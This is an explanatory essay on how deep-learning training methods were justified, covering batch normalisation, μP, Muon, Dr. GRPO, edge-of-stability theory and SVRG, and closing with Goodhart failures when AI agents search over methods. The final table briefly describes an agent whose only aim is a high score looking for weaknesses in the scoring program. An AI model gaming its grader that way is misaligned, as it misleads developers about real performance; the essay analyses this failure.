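Hoffmann and colleagues gave developers good advice about model size and data, although their reason for it was mostly wrong. Researchers also tested the accepted explanations for two well-known training methods and found them inadequate, but the methods kept working. The first, batch normalisation, rescales the signals inside a network. The second, the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, lets developers transfer a learning rate from a small model to a large one.

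### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed adding an extra step before each nonlinear function in a network, such as ReLU. During training, the step treats each unit of the network separately, using that unit's values across a batch of examples:

1. Compute the mean and variance of the values in the batch.
2. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation: x̂ = (x − mean)/√(variance + ε).
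3. Multiply by γ and add β, two numbers that the network learns along with its weights: y = γx̂ + β.

Suppose a unit's values for a batch of four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the variance is 5, so the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying these by γ = 2 and adding β = 1 gives outputs of about −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. If γ were the standard deviation and β the mean, the outputs would equal the original values, so batch normalisation doesn't restrict what the network can represent. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

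Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalization to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. As the earlier layers of a network train, the mean and spread of their outputs keep changing, so later layers have to keep readjusting. They expected that holding the mean and spread steady would speed up training.

Ioffe and Szegedy had little evidence that batch normalisation speeds up training by steadying the inputs to each layer. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical unit over 50,000 steps. With batch normalisation, the inputs drifted much less and the network learned faster. But the plots would have looked the same if the steadier inputs were only a side effect and something else had sped up the training.

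The evidence that batch normalization worked was much stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy added it to Inception, one of the best ImageNet classifiers of the time, and counted the training steps needed to match the original network's accuracy of 72.2%.

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% (millions) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation only | 13.3 | 72.7% |
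| Batch normalisation, other changes, 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 | 73.0% |
| Batch normalisation, other changes, 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 | 74.8% |

Batch normalisation alone cut the number of training steps by a factor of 2.3. The 14-fold reduction in the paper's abstract also depended on a higher learning rate and several other changes, including better shuffling of the data. Batch normalisation helped make the higher learning rate possible, since the original network's weights grew without limit when it was trained at five times its usual learning rate.

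### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, cite Rahimi and Recht's alchemy talk on how poorly batch normalisation was understood. To test the explanation that the method works by reducing shifts in each layer's inputs, they deliberately restored those shifts. They trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to every unit after batch normalisation. The noise had a non-zero mean, and its mean and spread changed at every step, so later layers never received stable inputs.

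The noisy network trained almost as fast as one with ordinary batch normalisation. It did much better than a plain network without batch normalisation, even though its inputs were less stable. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

Artificial noise may differ from the shift that learning causes, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift in a way closer to the original idea. They computed a layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the gradient again. According to the 2015 account, the earlier layers' learning disrupts the later layer, so the two gradients should differ, and batch normalisation should make them differ less. Instead, the difference was about the same or larger with batch normalisation. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear steps, the two gradients were almost the same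 when batch normalisation was not used. With batch normalisation, they were almost unrelated, yet the network trained far better.

The researchers also tried dividing by other measures of size, such as the average absolute value, which don't hold the variance steady. With these variants, the inputs shifted more than they did without normalisation, but the networks trained about as well as with batch normalisation. Together, these results undermine most of the original explanation.

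### Does batch normalisation smooth the loss?

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the loss and its gradient change more gradually as the weights move. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer distance, and the optimiser can take bigger steps. When they moved the weights along the gradient early in training, batch normalisation reduced the change in the gradient by a factor of up to almost 100.

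They also proved that adding the step to a layer limits the squared gradient with respect to that layer's outputs to γ²/σ² times its old value, where σ is the standard deviation across the batch. The limit is a quarter of the old value if γ is 1 and σ is 2, but four times the old value if γ is 2 and σ is 1, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the gradient shrinks. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) accordingly describes the smoothing as happening in certain situations.

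*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) found a more serious problem. The largest curvature settled at about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, whether or not a network used batch normalisation, so networks of both kinds ended up with about the same curvature at the same learning rate. Santurkar and colleagues' own plot of smoothness fits this, because at a learning rate of 0.1 both of their networks hovered around 20, which is 2/0.1.

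Another of the 2018 plots had shown a large difference in smoothness, but it measured how the gradient changed over a distance 30 times longer than the training step. When Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement over the length of the step, the difference disappeared. The network with batch normalisation still trained faster at every learning rate they compared. Their direct comparison used only 5,000 images and computed each gradient from all of them, so the result may not hold for ordinary training with small batches. They accept that smoothness over longer distances may explain why batch normalisation allows larger steps, but that would not explain why it trains faster at the same learning rate.

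### Transformers without normalisation layers

Transformers usually have layer normalisation, which averages over the units for one token instead of over a batch. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of these layers against their inputs in trained networks. The points often formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of them lay in its nearly straight middle, and the layer squashed the few extreme values. The team therefore replaced the whole layer with a function of that shape, which they called Dynamic Tanh:

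DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The network learns α, γ and β, and doesn't compute means or variances. In LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, each trained on 200 billion tokens, the final loss was within 0.01 of that with RMSNorm, the models' usual normalisation. An image model reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.3% with layer normalisation. Removing the tanh made training diverge, and fixing α instead of learning it lowered accuracy to 81.1%.

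These results show that a transformer can train well without computing averages at every step, but DyT still partly normalises its inputs, since α closely followed one divided by their standard deviation during training. The language models also needed careful tuning of α's starting value, which was 0.8 for attention layers at 7 billion weights and 0.2 at 70 billion. In early tests, DyT struggled to replace batch normalisation in ResNet image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues think layer normalisation is important because it squashes extreme values, but they leave open why DyT struggles in ResNets.

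Other researchers have tried to improve on tanh by theory and by search. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a function based on an inverse square root that treats extreme values more like real normalisation. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), Chen, Lu and colleagues tested which properties such a function needs. It had to be centred on zero, respond to small inputs, and keep rising or keep falling, and it worked better if its output was bounded. They then searched among functions with these properties. The best, based on the error function from statistics, reached 82.8% on ImageNet. In their tests, tanh reached 82.5% and an inverse-square-root function reached 82.2%, so a closer copy of layer normalisation was not a better replacement for it. The error-based function also had a higher training loss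 than normalised models, which suggests that it helps with new images and not with fitting the training data.

### How μP sets the learning rate

μP came from a mathematical theory of very wide networks. Like Qiu and colleagues' later rule for Muon, it aims to keep the change in each layer's outputs about the same at every width, where width is the number of units in a layer. If wide and narrow networks then learn at the same pace, the best learning rate for one should also suit the other. The usual set-up doesn't have this property. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, found that the best learning rate for a simple image network changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192.

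The rule for Adam follows from adding up small changes:

- One output of a layer is a sum over its C inputs, y = w₁x₁ + … + w_C x_C, with each input about 1 in size.
- Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so each weight moves by about η.
- The gradient for a weight is proportional to that weight's input. If the weight changes therefore line up with the inputs, all C contributions have the same sign and add up to about ηC.
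- Making the layer m times wider makes this change m times larger, so the learning rate should be η/m.

The third step assumes that the weight changes align with the current inputs. If the two were unrelated, the contributions would mostly cancel and add up to only about η√C. The table shows both cases for a layer with 256 inputs and one 16 times wider.

| Change in one output | 256 inputs, η = 0.004 | 4,096 inputs, η = 0.004 | 4,096 inputs, η = 0.00025 |
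|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes line up with inputs | 1.02 | 16.4 | 1.02 |
| Weight changes unrelated to inputs | 0.064 | 0.256 | 0.016 |

Dividing the learning rate by 16 changes the wide layer by the right amount if the assumption is true, but by only a quarter of that amount if it is false.

With Adam, μP reduces the learning rate only for the hidden and output layers, because the layer that turns tokens into lists of numbers doesn't have this problem and would barely learn in a wide model if its rate were reduced too. μP also starts the output weights smaller and changes the scaling inside attention.

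To use μP, a developer tunes a small model and copies the settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tested this on a translation model with 40 million weights. With the compute needed to try 5 settings on the full model, they could try 64 on a version a quarter as wide. When they repeated the search 25 times, the median translation score was 35.33 with μP and 35.00 with direct tuning. The greater benefit was reliability, since the 25th-percentile score was 35.27 with μP and 33.62 with direct tuning. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

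They also chose settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, by tuning a model with 13 million. BERT-large then reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. In their largest test, they used a model with 40 million weights to choose settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model, which reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 in a rerun with the original settings.

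The GPT-3 comparison is weaker than it looks because the rerun mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions. The μP model also used more precise arithmetic, because training kept diverging at lower precision. The translation and BERT results are better evidence that the method works, but none of these results shows that the weight changes stay aligned with the inputs. Yang and colleagues called useful transfer a theoretical puzzle. It requires the best learning rate to settle at a small width while the loss keeps improving as width increases, and they couldn't explain why that happens.

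### What happens after the start of training

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured the alignment directly while training LLaMA models with up to 1 billion weights. They considered relative changes, because a change of 0.1 matters more to an output of 1 than to an output of 10:

relative change in outputs = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

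The alignment ratio measures how well the latest weight change lines up with a layer's inputs, relative to how well the weights themselves do. Under μP's assumption, it is about the square root of the number of inputs, or 16 for 256 inputs and 64 for 4,096. The wider layer would then need relative weight changes a quarter as large. The measured ratio depended on width at first, but it soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide models. From then on, both needed the same relative weight changes, so μP's updates were too small for the wide model.

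Batch size is one reason the theory behind μP stops holding during training. With one token per batch, the update points exactly along that token's input. With B tokens, most of the update comes from other tokens. If their gradients are unrelated, their combined effect on a given token's output in a layer with C inputs is about √(B/C) times that token's own. Kosson and colleagues used batches of 1,048,576 tokens, so in a layer with 2,048 inputs the other tokens' effect would be about 23 times the token's own. In the theory, width grows without limit while the batch size stays fixed, so this effect vanishes. The theory's assumption holds briefly at the start of real training, when the tokens' gradients are largely aligned.

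After that, weight decay becomes the main influence. AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, while the updates make them grow. These effects eventually balance, and in a simplified model the relative change in the weights settles at about √(2ηλ) per step. The result for a wider network depends on which version of weight decay the developer uses. Dividing the learning rate by 16 also makes the decay 16 times weaker in the standard version, but leaves it unchanged in the independent version, which is equivalent to multiplying λ by 16.

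| Network | Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | Relative weight change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.004 | 0.1 | 2.8% |
| 16 times wider, μP with standard weight decay | 0.00025 | 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 16 times wider, μP with independent weight decay | 0.00025 | 1.6 | 2.8% |

Standard weight decay keeps the wide network's relative weight changes at a quarter of the narrow one's, as μP prescribes. In the experiments it transferred learning rates badly, though it should have transferred them best if the alignment assumption were right. Independent weight decay, which eventually cancels μP's correction, transferred them well. Kosson and colleagues also controlled the relative changes directly and confirmed that following μP's prescription throughout training works poorly.

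With independent weight decay, μP's main effect is to make the early updates smaller, which works like an extra learning-rate warm-up. In one layer of a model 16 times wider than the base model, relative weight changes with μP started at 1/16 of the size they had without it, then gradually caught up. Researchers then replaced μP's correction with an explicit warm-up, multiplying the learning rate by a factor that grew exponentially from 1/16 to 1. Learning rates again transferred well, though the schedule needed tuning and was a little less stable at high learning rates. An ordinary linear warm-up did not work as well, even when it lasted for half the run.

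These experiments are strong evidence about AdamW in models of this size. They don't refute the mathematics of μP, which describes infinitely wide networks, and they used a simplified version of the method. The assumption also failed in image networks, but learning rates transferred less well in those networks even with independent weight decay, and the extra warm-up was unnecessary. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may avoid much of the problem by keeping alignment low and steady throughout training.

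### What a false explanation costs

A developer who used batch normalisation or μP exactly as its inventors had tested it lost nothing by believing the wrong explanation. The harm comes when someone uses the explanation to choose a variant. Anyone who believed in internal covariate shift would have rejected the alternative normalisers that Santurkar and colleagues tried, because those normalisers made the shift worse. Other researchers made reducing the shift a design goal. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) describes a method for doing this without batch averages. The method's designers also wanted to overcome batch normalisation's inability to train on batches of one example, so their effort wasn't necessarily wasted.

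The possible harm was greater for μP. Its explanation supports using standard weight decay, which is also the default in PyTorch, a popular software library for training networks. The resulting error grows with the square root of the increase in width, so the relative weight changes are four times too small at 16 times the width and eight times too small at 64 times the width. The false explanation therefore does the most harm in the largest models, where developers have the least opportunity to check it. Yang and colleagues had warned that weight decay might not transfer, but only because the right amount depends on the size of the dataset, so their warning would not have helped a developer choose which version to use.

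### Are explanations dispensable?

People who choose methods by their scores can cite both cases. Developers kept using batch normalisation while researchers proposed and then dropped explanations for it. Several groups found by experiment that μP needs independent weight decay before Kosson and colleagues worked out why. In the dispute over random rewards, too, the gains remained after some of the explanations for them had failed.

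Researchers already knew that networks train faster when their inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and the idea of internal covariate shift gave Ioffe and Szegedy a reason to do the same for every layer with batch normalisation. μP also came from a theory. In both cases, the explanation led people to a useful method even though it turned out to be at least partly wrong. These cases don't show how often that happens, because people forget the false ideas that led nowhere.

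An account of a method's mechanism can also remain correct when the wider explanation built around it fails. Ioffe and Szegedy pointed out that if a layer's weights double, batch normalisation cancels the doubling and the gradient for those weights halves. This follows from simple algebra, and it is one reason to measure weight changes relative to the weights' size, as Kosson and colleagues did.

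### Experiments that could have refuted them

These cases more strongly support the lesson that an explanation needs a test it could fail. The noise experiment could distinguish a cause from a side effect, which Ioffe and Szegedy's plots could not do. Good transfer of learning rates couldn't confirm the alignment assumption, because a hidden warm-up would also produce it. Measuring the alignment during training showed whether the assumption held. The noise experiment needed only a small image network and 15,000 training steps, so researchers could have run it in 2015.

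One such test isn't always enough. The smoother-loss explanation passed a test it could have failed when Santurkar and colleagues took their measurements in 2018. Doubts arose only when other researchers measured smoothness over the distance the optimiser moves. A good test therefore has to measure what happens in training, and it helps if people with no stake in the explanation design it. Even a clear refutation may not reach everyone. In 2025, Chen, Lu and colleagues still suggested that centring a function on zero could reduce internal covariate shifts.

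Kosson and colleagues' account should be tested in the same way. It implies that standard and independent weight decay should behave almost identically in very short runs, because decay has too little time to change the weights much. With a learning rate of 0.004 and λ of 0.1, decay shrinks the weights by 0.04% per step, so the difference should be small after a few hundred steps and clear after several thousand. If standard weight decay transferred learning rates badly even in the shortest runs, the account would be missing something important.

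## Has theory produced better training methods?

Theory led people to both batch normalisation and μP, even though parts of the theory were wrong. Theory can also correct a method already in use, or explain one without improving it. Crediting theory fairly requires separating what people derived in advance from what they found by trying things. Muon is the best case to start with because the people involved left a clear record of both.

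### The derivation behind Muon

Muon descends from Shampoo, an optimiser that Gupta, Koren and Singer published in 2018. Shampoo keeps two running totals of a weight matrix's gradients G, one for its rows (L) and one for its columns (R), and updates the weights by

W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Shampoo's inventors justified it with theory about convex losses, which neural networks don't have. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) looked for a justification that didn't need convexity. They removed the running totals, so that L and R depended only on the current gradient. The formula then reduces to UVᵀ, the gradient with all its stretches (singular values) set to one.

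They also gave a reason to want such an update. For a one-layer linear network with a squared-error loss, they proved that a weight change ΔW leaves the loss no higher than

old loss + (slope of the loss along ΔW) + ½ (d_in/d_out) × (largest stretch of ΔW)²

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The largest stretch is the matrix's spectral norm. The last term is a penalty for moving too far, and it depends only on the largest stretch. An optimiser can therefore raise all the other stretches to the same level without increasing the penalty.

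Suppose a gradient matrix has one stretch (singular value) of 10 and a hundred of 0.1. If the update is proportional to the gradient and scaled so that its largest stretch is 1, its other hundred stretches are 0.01 each, and the slope term is −(10 × 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.01) = −10.1. If all the update's stretches are 1 instead, the slope term is −(10 × 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 1) = −20. The penalty is the same for both updates because their largest stretch is the same.

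Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be too slow. Bernstein and Newhouse proposed an iteration, which they later learned was decades old, that needs only matrix multiplication:

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each pass changes every stretch s to 1.5s − 0.5s³ and leaves the directions alone, so the stretches move towards 1.

### A speed contest finishes the design

Keller Jordan and collaborators turned this into Muon in autumn 2024, while competing in a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Muon adds the new gradient to a running total of past ones (the momentum), then makes the result approximately orthogonal, bringing its stretches close to one. Switching from AdamW to Muon that October made the record run 1.35 times as fast. The next twelve records, set by seven people, all used Muon. The contest offers some protection against a badly tuned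 baseline, because anyone who could tune AdamW well enough to beat Muon could have switched back and taken the record.

Jordan's group replaced the 1.5 and −0.5 with three tuned numbers, so that each pass changes a stretch s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. The table shows the value of a stretch after five passes of each version.

| Starting stretch | After five passes, original iteration | After five passes, Muon's iteration |
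|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Muon's version never settles at 1, but it amplifies weak directions much faster. The group accepted the error because stretch factors between about 0.7 and 1.3 did not harm training. That tolerance came from trials rather than a derivation, as did several other parts of the method.

| Part of Muon | Origin |
|---|---|
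| Equal stretches | Derived, although others had tried the idea before |
| Iteration that needs only matrix multiplication | Known mathematics, which theorists suggested for this use |
| Coefficients of the iteration | Numerical tuning |
| Adding momentum before equalising the stretches | Trial |
| AdamW for the layer that turns tokens into numbers | Trial, in agreement with theory that this layer needs different treatment |
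| AdamW for the output layer | Trial, with no support from the theory |
| Separate updates for the query, key and value weights in attention | Trial |

These details mattered. In 2022, Tuddenham and colleagues equalised the stretches first and added momentum afterwards, and well-tuned gradient descent with momentum beat their optimiser. Anyone judging the idea by that result would have dropped it. The theorists' influence on Muon is well documented. Bernstein had been discussing a closely related algorithm in public for months, and Jordan took the iteration from the 2024 paper's appendix. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, which extends the argument to whole networks by choosing a different norm for each type of layer, also reports that Muon used its methods.

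### A random version works as well

If the spectral-norm argument explains Muon's success, an optimiser that doesn't follow it should do worse. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues tested this in *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) with a deliberately absurd optimiser called Kaon, which keeps the gradient's singular vectors but replaces its singular values with effectively random numbers. On language models about the size of GPT-2, with each optimiser's learning rate tuned, Kaon closely matched Muon.

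They also tried a family of optimisers that change each stretch s to s^(1−2c), up to an overall scale. With c = 0 this is ordinary gradient descent, and with c = ½ every stretch becomes 1, as in Muon. Above ½, the order of the stretches reverses, so the weakest directions get the largest steps. A value of about ⅔ worked roughly as well as Muon. No version of the steepest-descent argument that treats all directions alike can justify an update that reverses the order.

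The gradient's largest stretches do seem to hinder training. When Shumaylov and colleagues set the largest few to zero and left the rest unchanged, gradient descent improved but still performed worse than Muon. The theory may therefore be useful mainly for the idea of keeping a few strong directions from dominating, while its exact prescription matters little. Shumaylov and colleagues think Muon's real advantage is that its step size suits the update it makes, but they base this on a simplified model and admit that the quantities involved are hard to predict. Their experiments also used much smaller models than those developers now train with Muon.

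### What the theory could predict about large models

By 2026, developers had used Muon to train some of the largest open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, trained with Muon on 33 trillion tokens. Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, was trained with a variant called MuonClip, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-weight model trained with Muon on 17 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss.

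That smooth run is weaker evidence for Muon than it appears. All these models are mixtures of experts, in which a small layer called a router chooses the experts for each token. Hernanz (2026) points out in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* that the experts collapsed in early runs of Trinity Large and the developers then made six changes at once, so nobody knows which change helped. But Muon's wide adoption does show that a method that came from theory can stay in use at sizes where a failed run wastes a lot of computing time.

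Developers of these models have also used reasoning about Muon to decide how to apply it, with mixed results. An attention layer contains several heads, which respond to different things in the text but have their query weights stored together in one large matrix. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) argues that equalising the whole matrix gives all heads the same correction, while splitting it first gives each head its own. Splitting worked better, and the paper cites similar gains in GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The idea resembles an earlier finding, made by trial and error, that query, key and value weights should be updated separately, so theory may not deserve all the credit.

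Developers disagree about whether to train the router with Muon. The developers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use AdamW, partly because each of the router's outputs scores a different expert, which leaves little shared structure for Muon to use. DeepSeek-V4's developers appear to use Muon. Hernanz found that switching the router from Muon to AdamW raised the loss slightly at every seed in models with 55 and 108 million active weights. Those models have at least 50 times fewer active weights than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4, so the result doesn't settle the disagreement.

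Hernanz also predicted that Muon would make experts easier to balance, but this prediction failed. Busy experts get more training, which attracts more tokens to them. Muon gives an expert the same size of update however many tokens it receives, so it should weaken this feedback. A common balancing method adds a correction to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert is too busy. The gap between the largest and smallest corrections shows how hard a layer is to balance. In the first layer with experts, Muon widened this gap from 0.084 to 0.194 on average.

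The overload occurred because training the other layers with Muon made the inputs to the first router more alike, so the router scored the same experts highest for most tokens. Subtracting the average input removed the overload in short runs and barely changed the loss. The original reasoning about a single expert was correct, but it left out this larger effect.

### An error in a reinforcement learning formula

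Theory made a different contribution to GRPO, the rule used in the random-reward experiments, which gives an answer a positive advantage if it beat its group's average. In the original version, the program averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. If answer i has advantage Aᵢ and length |oᵢ|, each of its tokens therefore has a weight proportional to

Aᵢ/|oᵢ|

Here are two wrong answers with the same advantage:

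| Length of wrong answer (tokens) | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Each token in the long answer gets a tenth of the penalty, so training favors longer answers when the model is wrong. When the model is correct, it favors shorter answers, because each of their tokens gets more of the reward.

The standard derivation does not include the division by length. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. To raise the expected reward, the update should multiply the gradient of that sum by the advantage, A. Every token then has weight A, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000.

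GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is another departure from the derivation. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5. If 15 are correct, it is about 0.24, so the same difference in reward counts about twice as much on the easier problem.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed both divisions in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and called the result Dr. GRPO. With the original rule, answers kept getting longer even when the reward had almost stopped improving, and wrong answers grew the most. The corrected rule kept wrong answers much shorter at similar accuracy. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 43.3% on AIME'24 after training with the corrected rule. That test has too few questions to reveal a small difference in accuracy between the two rules, so the evidence is stronger for the reduction in tokens.

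The analysis also suggests that some of the growth in answer length during training may have come from the formula. Researchers had often taken this growth as a sign that a model was learning to reason more carefully.

The reinforcement learning study by Khatri and colleagues, also from 2025, partly supports this analysis. In their trials, removing the division by the standard deviation made little difference to performance. Of the three ways they tested to average the loss, the best gave equal weight to all tokens written for the same problem, which removes the length bias among answers to that problem. A search over averaging methods could therefore have found a similar fix. But algebra allowed researchers to find the error without a training run and to predict a side effect that a leaderboard of accuracy scores would not have shown.

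### Curvature at the edge of stability

Theorists have made more progress in explaining ordinary gradient descent, but so far with less practical benefit. They have studied why the curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stays there, a state known as the edge of stability. At a learning rate of 0.02, this threshold is 100. In a valley with a curvature of 90, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by −0.8, so the weights cross the valley but end up closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 110, the factor is −1.2, so each step takes the weights farther from the bottom.

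A loss with two weights shows why training doesn't blow up there:

loss = ½yx²

The curvature in the x direction is y. If x bounces between 0.1 and −0.1, its average is zero, but the gradient for y is ½x² = 0.005 on both sides, so every bounce pushes y down, towards a flatter part of the valley. Along a smooth path through the middle, where x is zero, nothing would push y down.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) built a general method on this effect in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They wrote an equation for the average path, with an extra term for the push that the bouncing causes. They set the size of the bouncing to whatever keeps the curvature at the boundary. In the example, if the rest of training raises y at a rate of 0.005, x has to bounce by about 0.1 to cancel that increase. The derivation is informal, but the equations closely predicted the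 long-term paths of real networks.

They also applied the method to RMSProp, a forerunner of Adam that divides each gradient by its typical recent size. By their account, RMSProp adapts to the local curvature and also moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. The second effect is not apparent from the optimiser's formula, and people had used RMSProp for more than a decade without knowing about it.

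No widely used optimiser has come from this work yet, though it helps explain why developers warm up the learning rate. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.02 lowers the stability boundary on curvature from 2,000 to 100, and a gradual rise gives the curvature time to fall as the boundary does. But developers were already using warm-up because it helped. The central flows theory covers only gradients computed from all the data, while large models use batches, whose noise changes how the curvature behaves. Simon and colleagues want a mature theory to greatly reduce the need for tuning. An equation that predicts the average path of training might eventually let a developer choose a learning rate without a search.

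### Variance reduction: a good theorem and a poor method

A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient from all the data. In 2013, Johnson and Zhang proposed a way to remove much of the noise, called SVRG. Every so often, the program saves a copy of the weights, w̃, and computes the full gradient there. For each later batch i, it uses

gᵢ(w) − gᵢ(w̃) + full gradient at w̃

If batch i gives an unusually large gradient at the current weights w, it probably did at w̃ too, so the subtraction cancels most of the error in the gradient estimate. For suitable convex losses, reducing the remaining error to 0.0001 takes plain stochastic gradient descent about 100 times as many steps as reducing it to 0.01, while SVRG takes about twice as many.

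Defazio and Bottou (2019) tested SVRG on image networks in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*. SVRG did not beat ordinary gradient descent with momentum on modern architectures. Standard training practices, including batch normalisation, caused some of the trouble. Developers also randomly crop and flip images, and some networks switch off random units, so the same batch gives different gradients for reasons unrelated to the weights. Defazio and Bottou worked around these problems, for example by reusing the same random crops at both sets of weights, but SVRG's results were still disappointing.

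The main remaining reason was that the weights of a modern network move away from the saved copy too quickly. If the batch gradients at w and w̃ are equally noisy and have correlation ρ, the corrected gradient has

2(1 − ρ)

times the original variance. At a correlation of 0.95, the correction removes 90% of the variance. At 0.3, it increases the variance by 40%. In the larger networks, the correction soon made the gradient noisier than if they had left it alone. SVRG also needs a second gradient for every batch, plus the full gradients, so it would have to reduce the noise considerably just to break even.

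The same algebra suggests scaling down the correction. Multiplying it by a number α changes the variance to 1 + α² − 2αρ times the original, which is smallest when α = ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, the best α reduces the variance by 9%, whereas the full correction increases it by 40%. *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that a coefficient that shrinks during training lowered the training loss on several image datasets. MARS applies a scaled-down correction to AdamW, but it fell well short of its claimed twofold speedup when Wen and colleagues compared it with a tuned AdamW.

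The theorem about SVRG is still true, but neural networks don't meet its assumptions, so a developer who chose SVRG for its guarantee would have wasted computing time. A short test would have revealed the problem but not its cause. Defazio and Bottou found the cause by measuring the variance during training, which showed others what to repair.

### How much credit does theory deserve?

The table compares these cases with earlier ones.

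| Method | Contribution of theory | Contribution of trial |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Suggested the update and a fast way to compute it | Settled most details and showed that it worked |
| μP | Originated the scaling rule | Revealed which kind of weight decay it needs |
| Dr. GRPO | Identified an error and its side effect | Confirmed that removing it saves tokens |
| Batch normalisation | Suggested the method for a reason that later failed | Showed that it worked anyway |
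| Gated feed-forward layers | Offered a partial explanation years later | Found the method |
| Learning-rate warm-up | Helped explain it | Found the method |
| SVRG | Originated a method that was poor for deep networks | Exposed the failure |

Theory originated or suggested four of these seven methods and repaired one, which is better than its critics would expect. But researchers mostly write about theories that produced results, so the table probably includes too few failures. All the successes also needed trials to finish or confirm them. Theory seems to have been useful for proposing and correcting methods, but a poor substitute for testing them.

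Wen and colleagues chose which optimisers to test without regard to this question, so their results allow a somewhat better comparison. The fastest optimisers were matrix-based, an approach that grew out of theoretical work. Lion, which came from a computer search over possible update rules, ended up close to AdamW once both were well tuned. However, Sophia, which also came from theory, gave no significant speedup. Lion is also limited evidence of what search can achieve, because current AI agents can try far more ideas than the early system that found it.

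### A register of predictions

A fair count of theory's successes would have to begin before anyone knew the results. Theorists could publicly register each proposed change to a training method, along with the reason for it, the expected gain and the model sizes where that gain should hold. Practitioners and search programs would register the same number of proposals without reasons. An independent team would then test all the proposals with equal tuning and new random seeds, including at model sizes that none of the proposers had tried. Everyone would have the same computing budget for developing their ideas, because a theorist who runs a thousand trials before making a prediction is partly choosing by measured results.

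If 10% of ordinary proposals succeed and 30% of those from theory do, the register would need about 60 proposals of each kind to distinguish the two rates reliably. If the rates turned out equal, theorists would have to justify their work by its explanations or by the training runs it saves. If theory did better only at the untried model sizes, developers would have a good reason to use it for large models and to choose methods for small ones by trial.

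The register should also record predictions of failure, which are harder to make by extending a trend. The dispute over routers would be a good first entry. The Qwen team's argument implies that Muon should bring little benefit to a router at any size and may make it unstable, while Hernanz's results from small models favour Muon. Each side could predict the loss and the balance between experts in a model with several billion active weights, then train it with and without Muon on the router.

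## What happens when the search optimises the measure itself?

AI agents can now propose, train and score hundreds of training methods without anyone choosing the individual trials. A search of that size is more likely to find a good method than a few researchers are, but it is also more likely to find one that raises the score without achieving what the developer wants. This makes it a hard test of choosing methods by their measured outcomes.

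### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures behind Goodhart's law into four categories by cause. The examples below apply these categories to training methods.

| Kind | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains error, so choosing high scores also chooses large errors | The best of 20 methods owes part of its lead to a lucky seed |
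| Extremal | The search reaches cases unlike those in which the score and the goal agreed | Longer answers were better in the data behind a reward, so training produces answers far longer than any in those data |
| Causal | The developer changes something that goes along with the goal but doesn't bring it about | Knowledgeable models do well on multiple-choice tests, so a developer drills a model in the test's format, which adds no knowledge |
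| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim acts on the score | An agent whose only aim is a high score looks for weaknesses in the scoring program |

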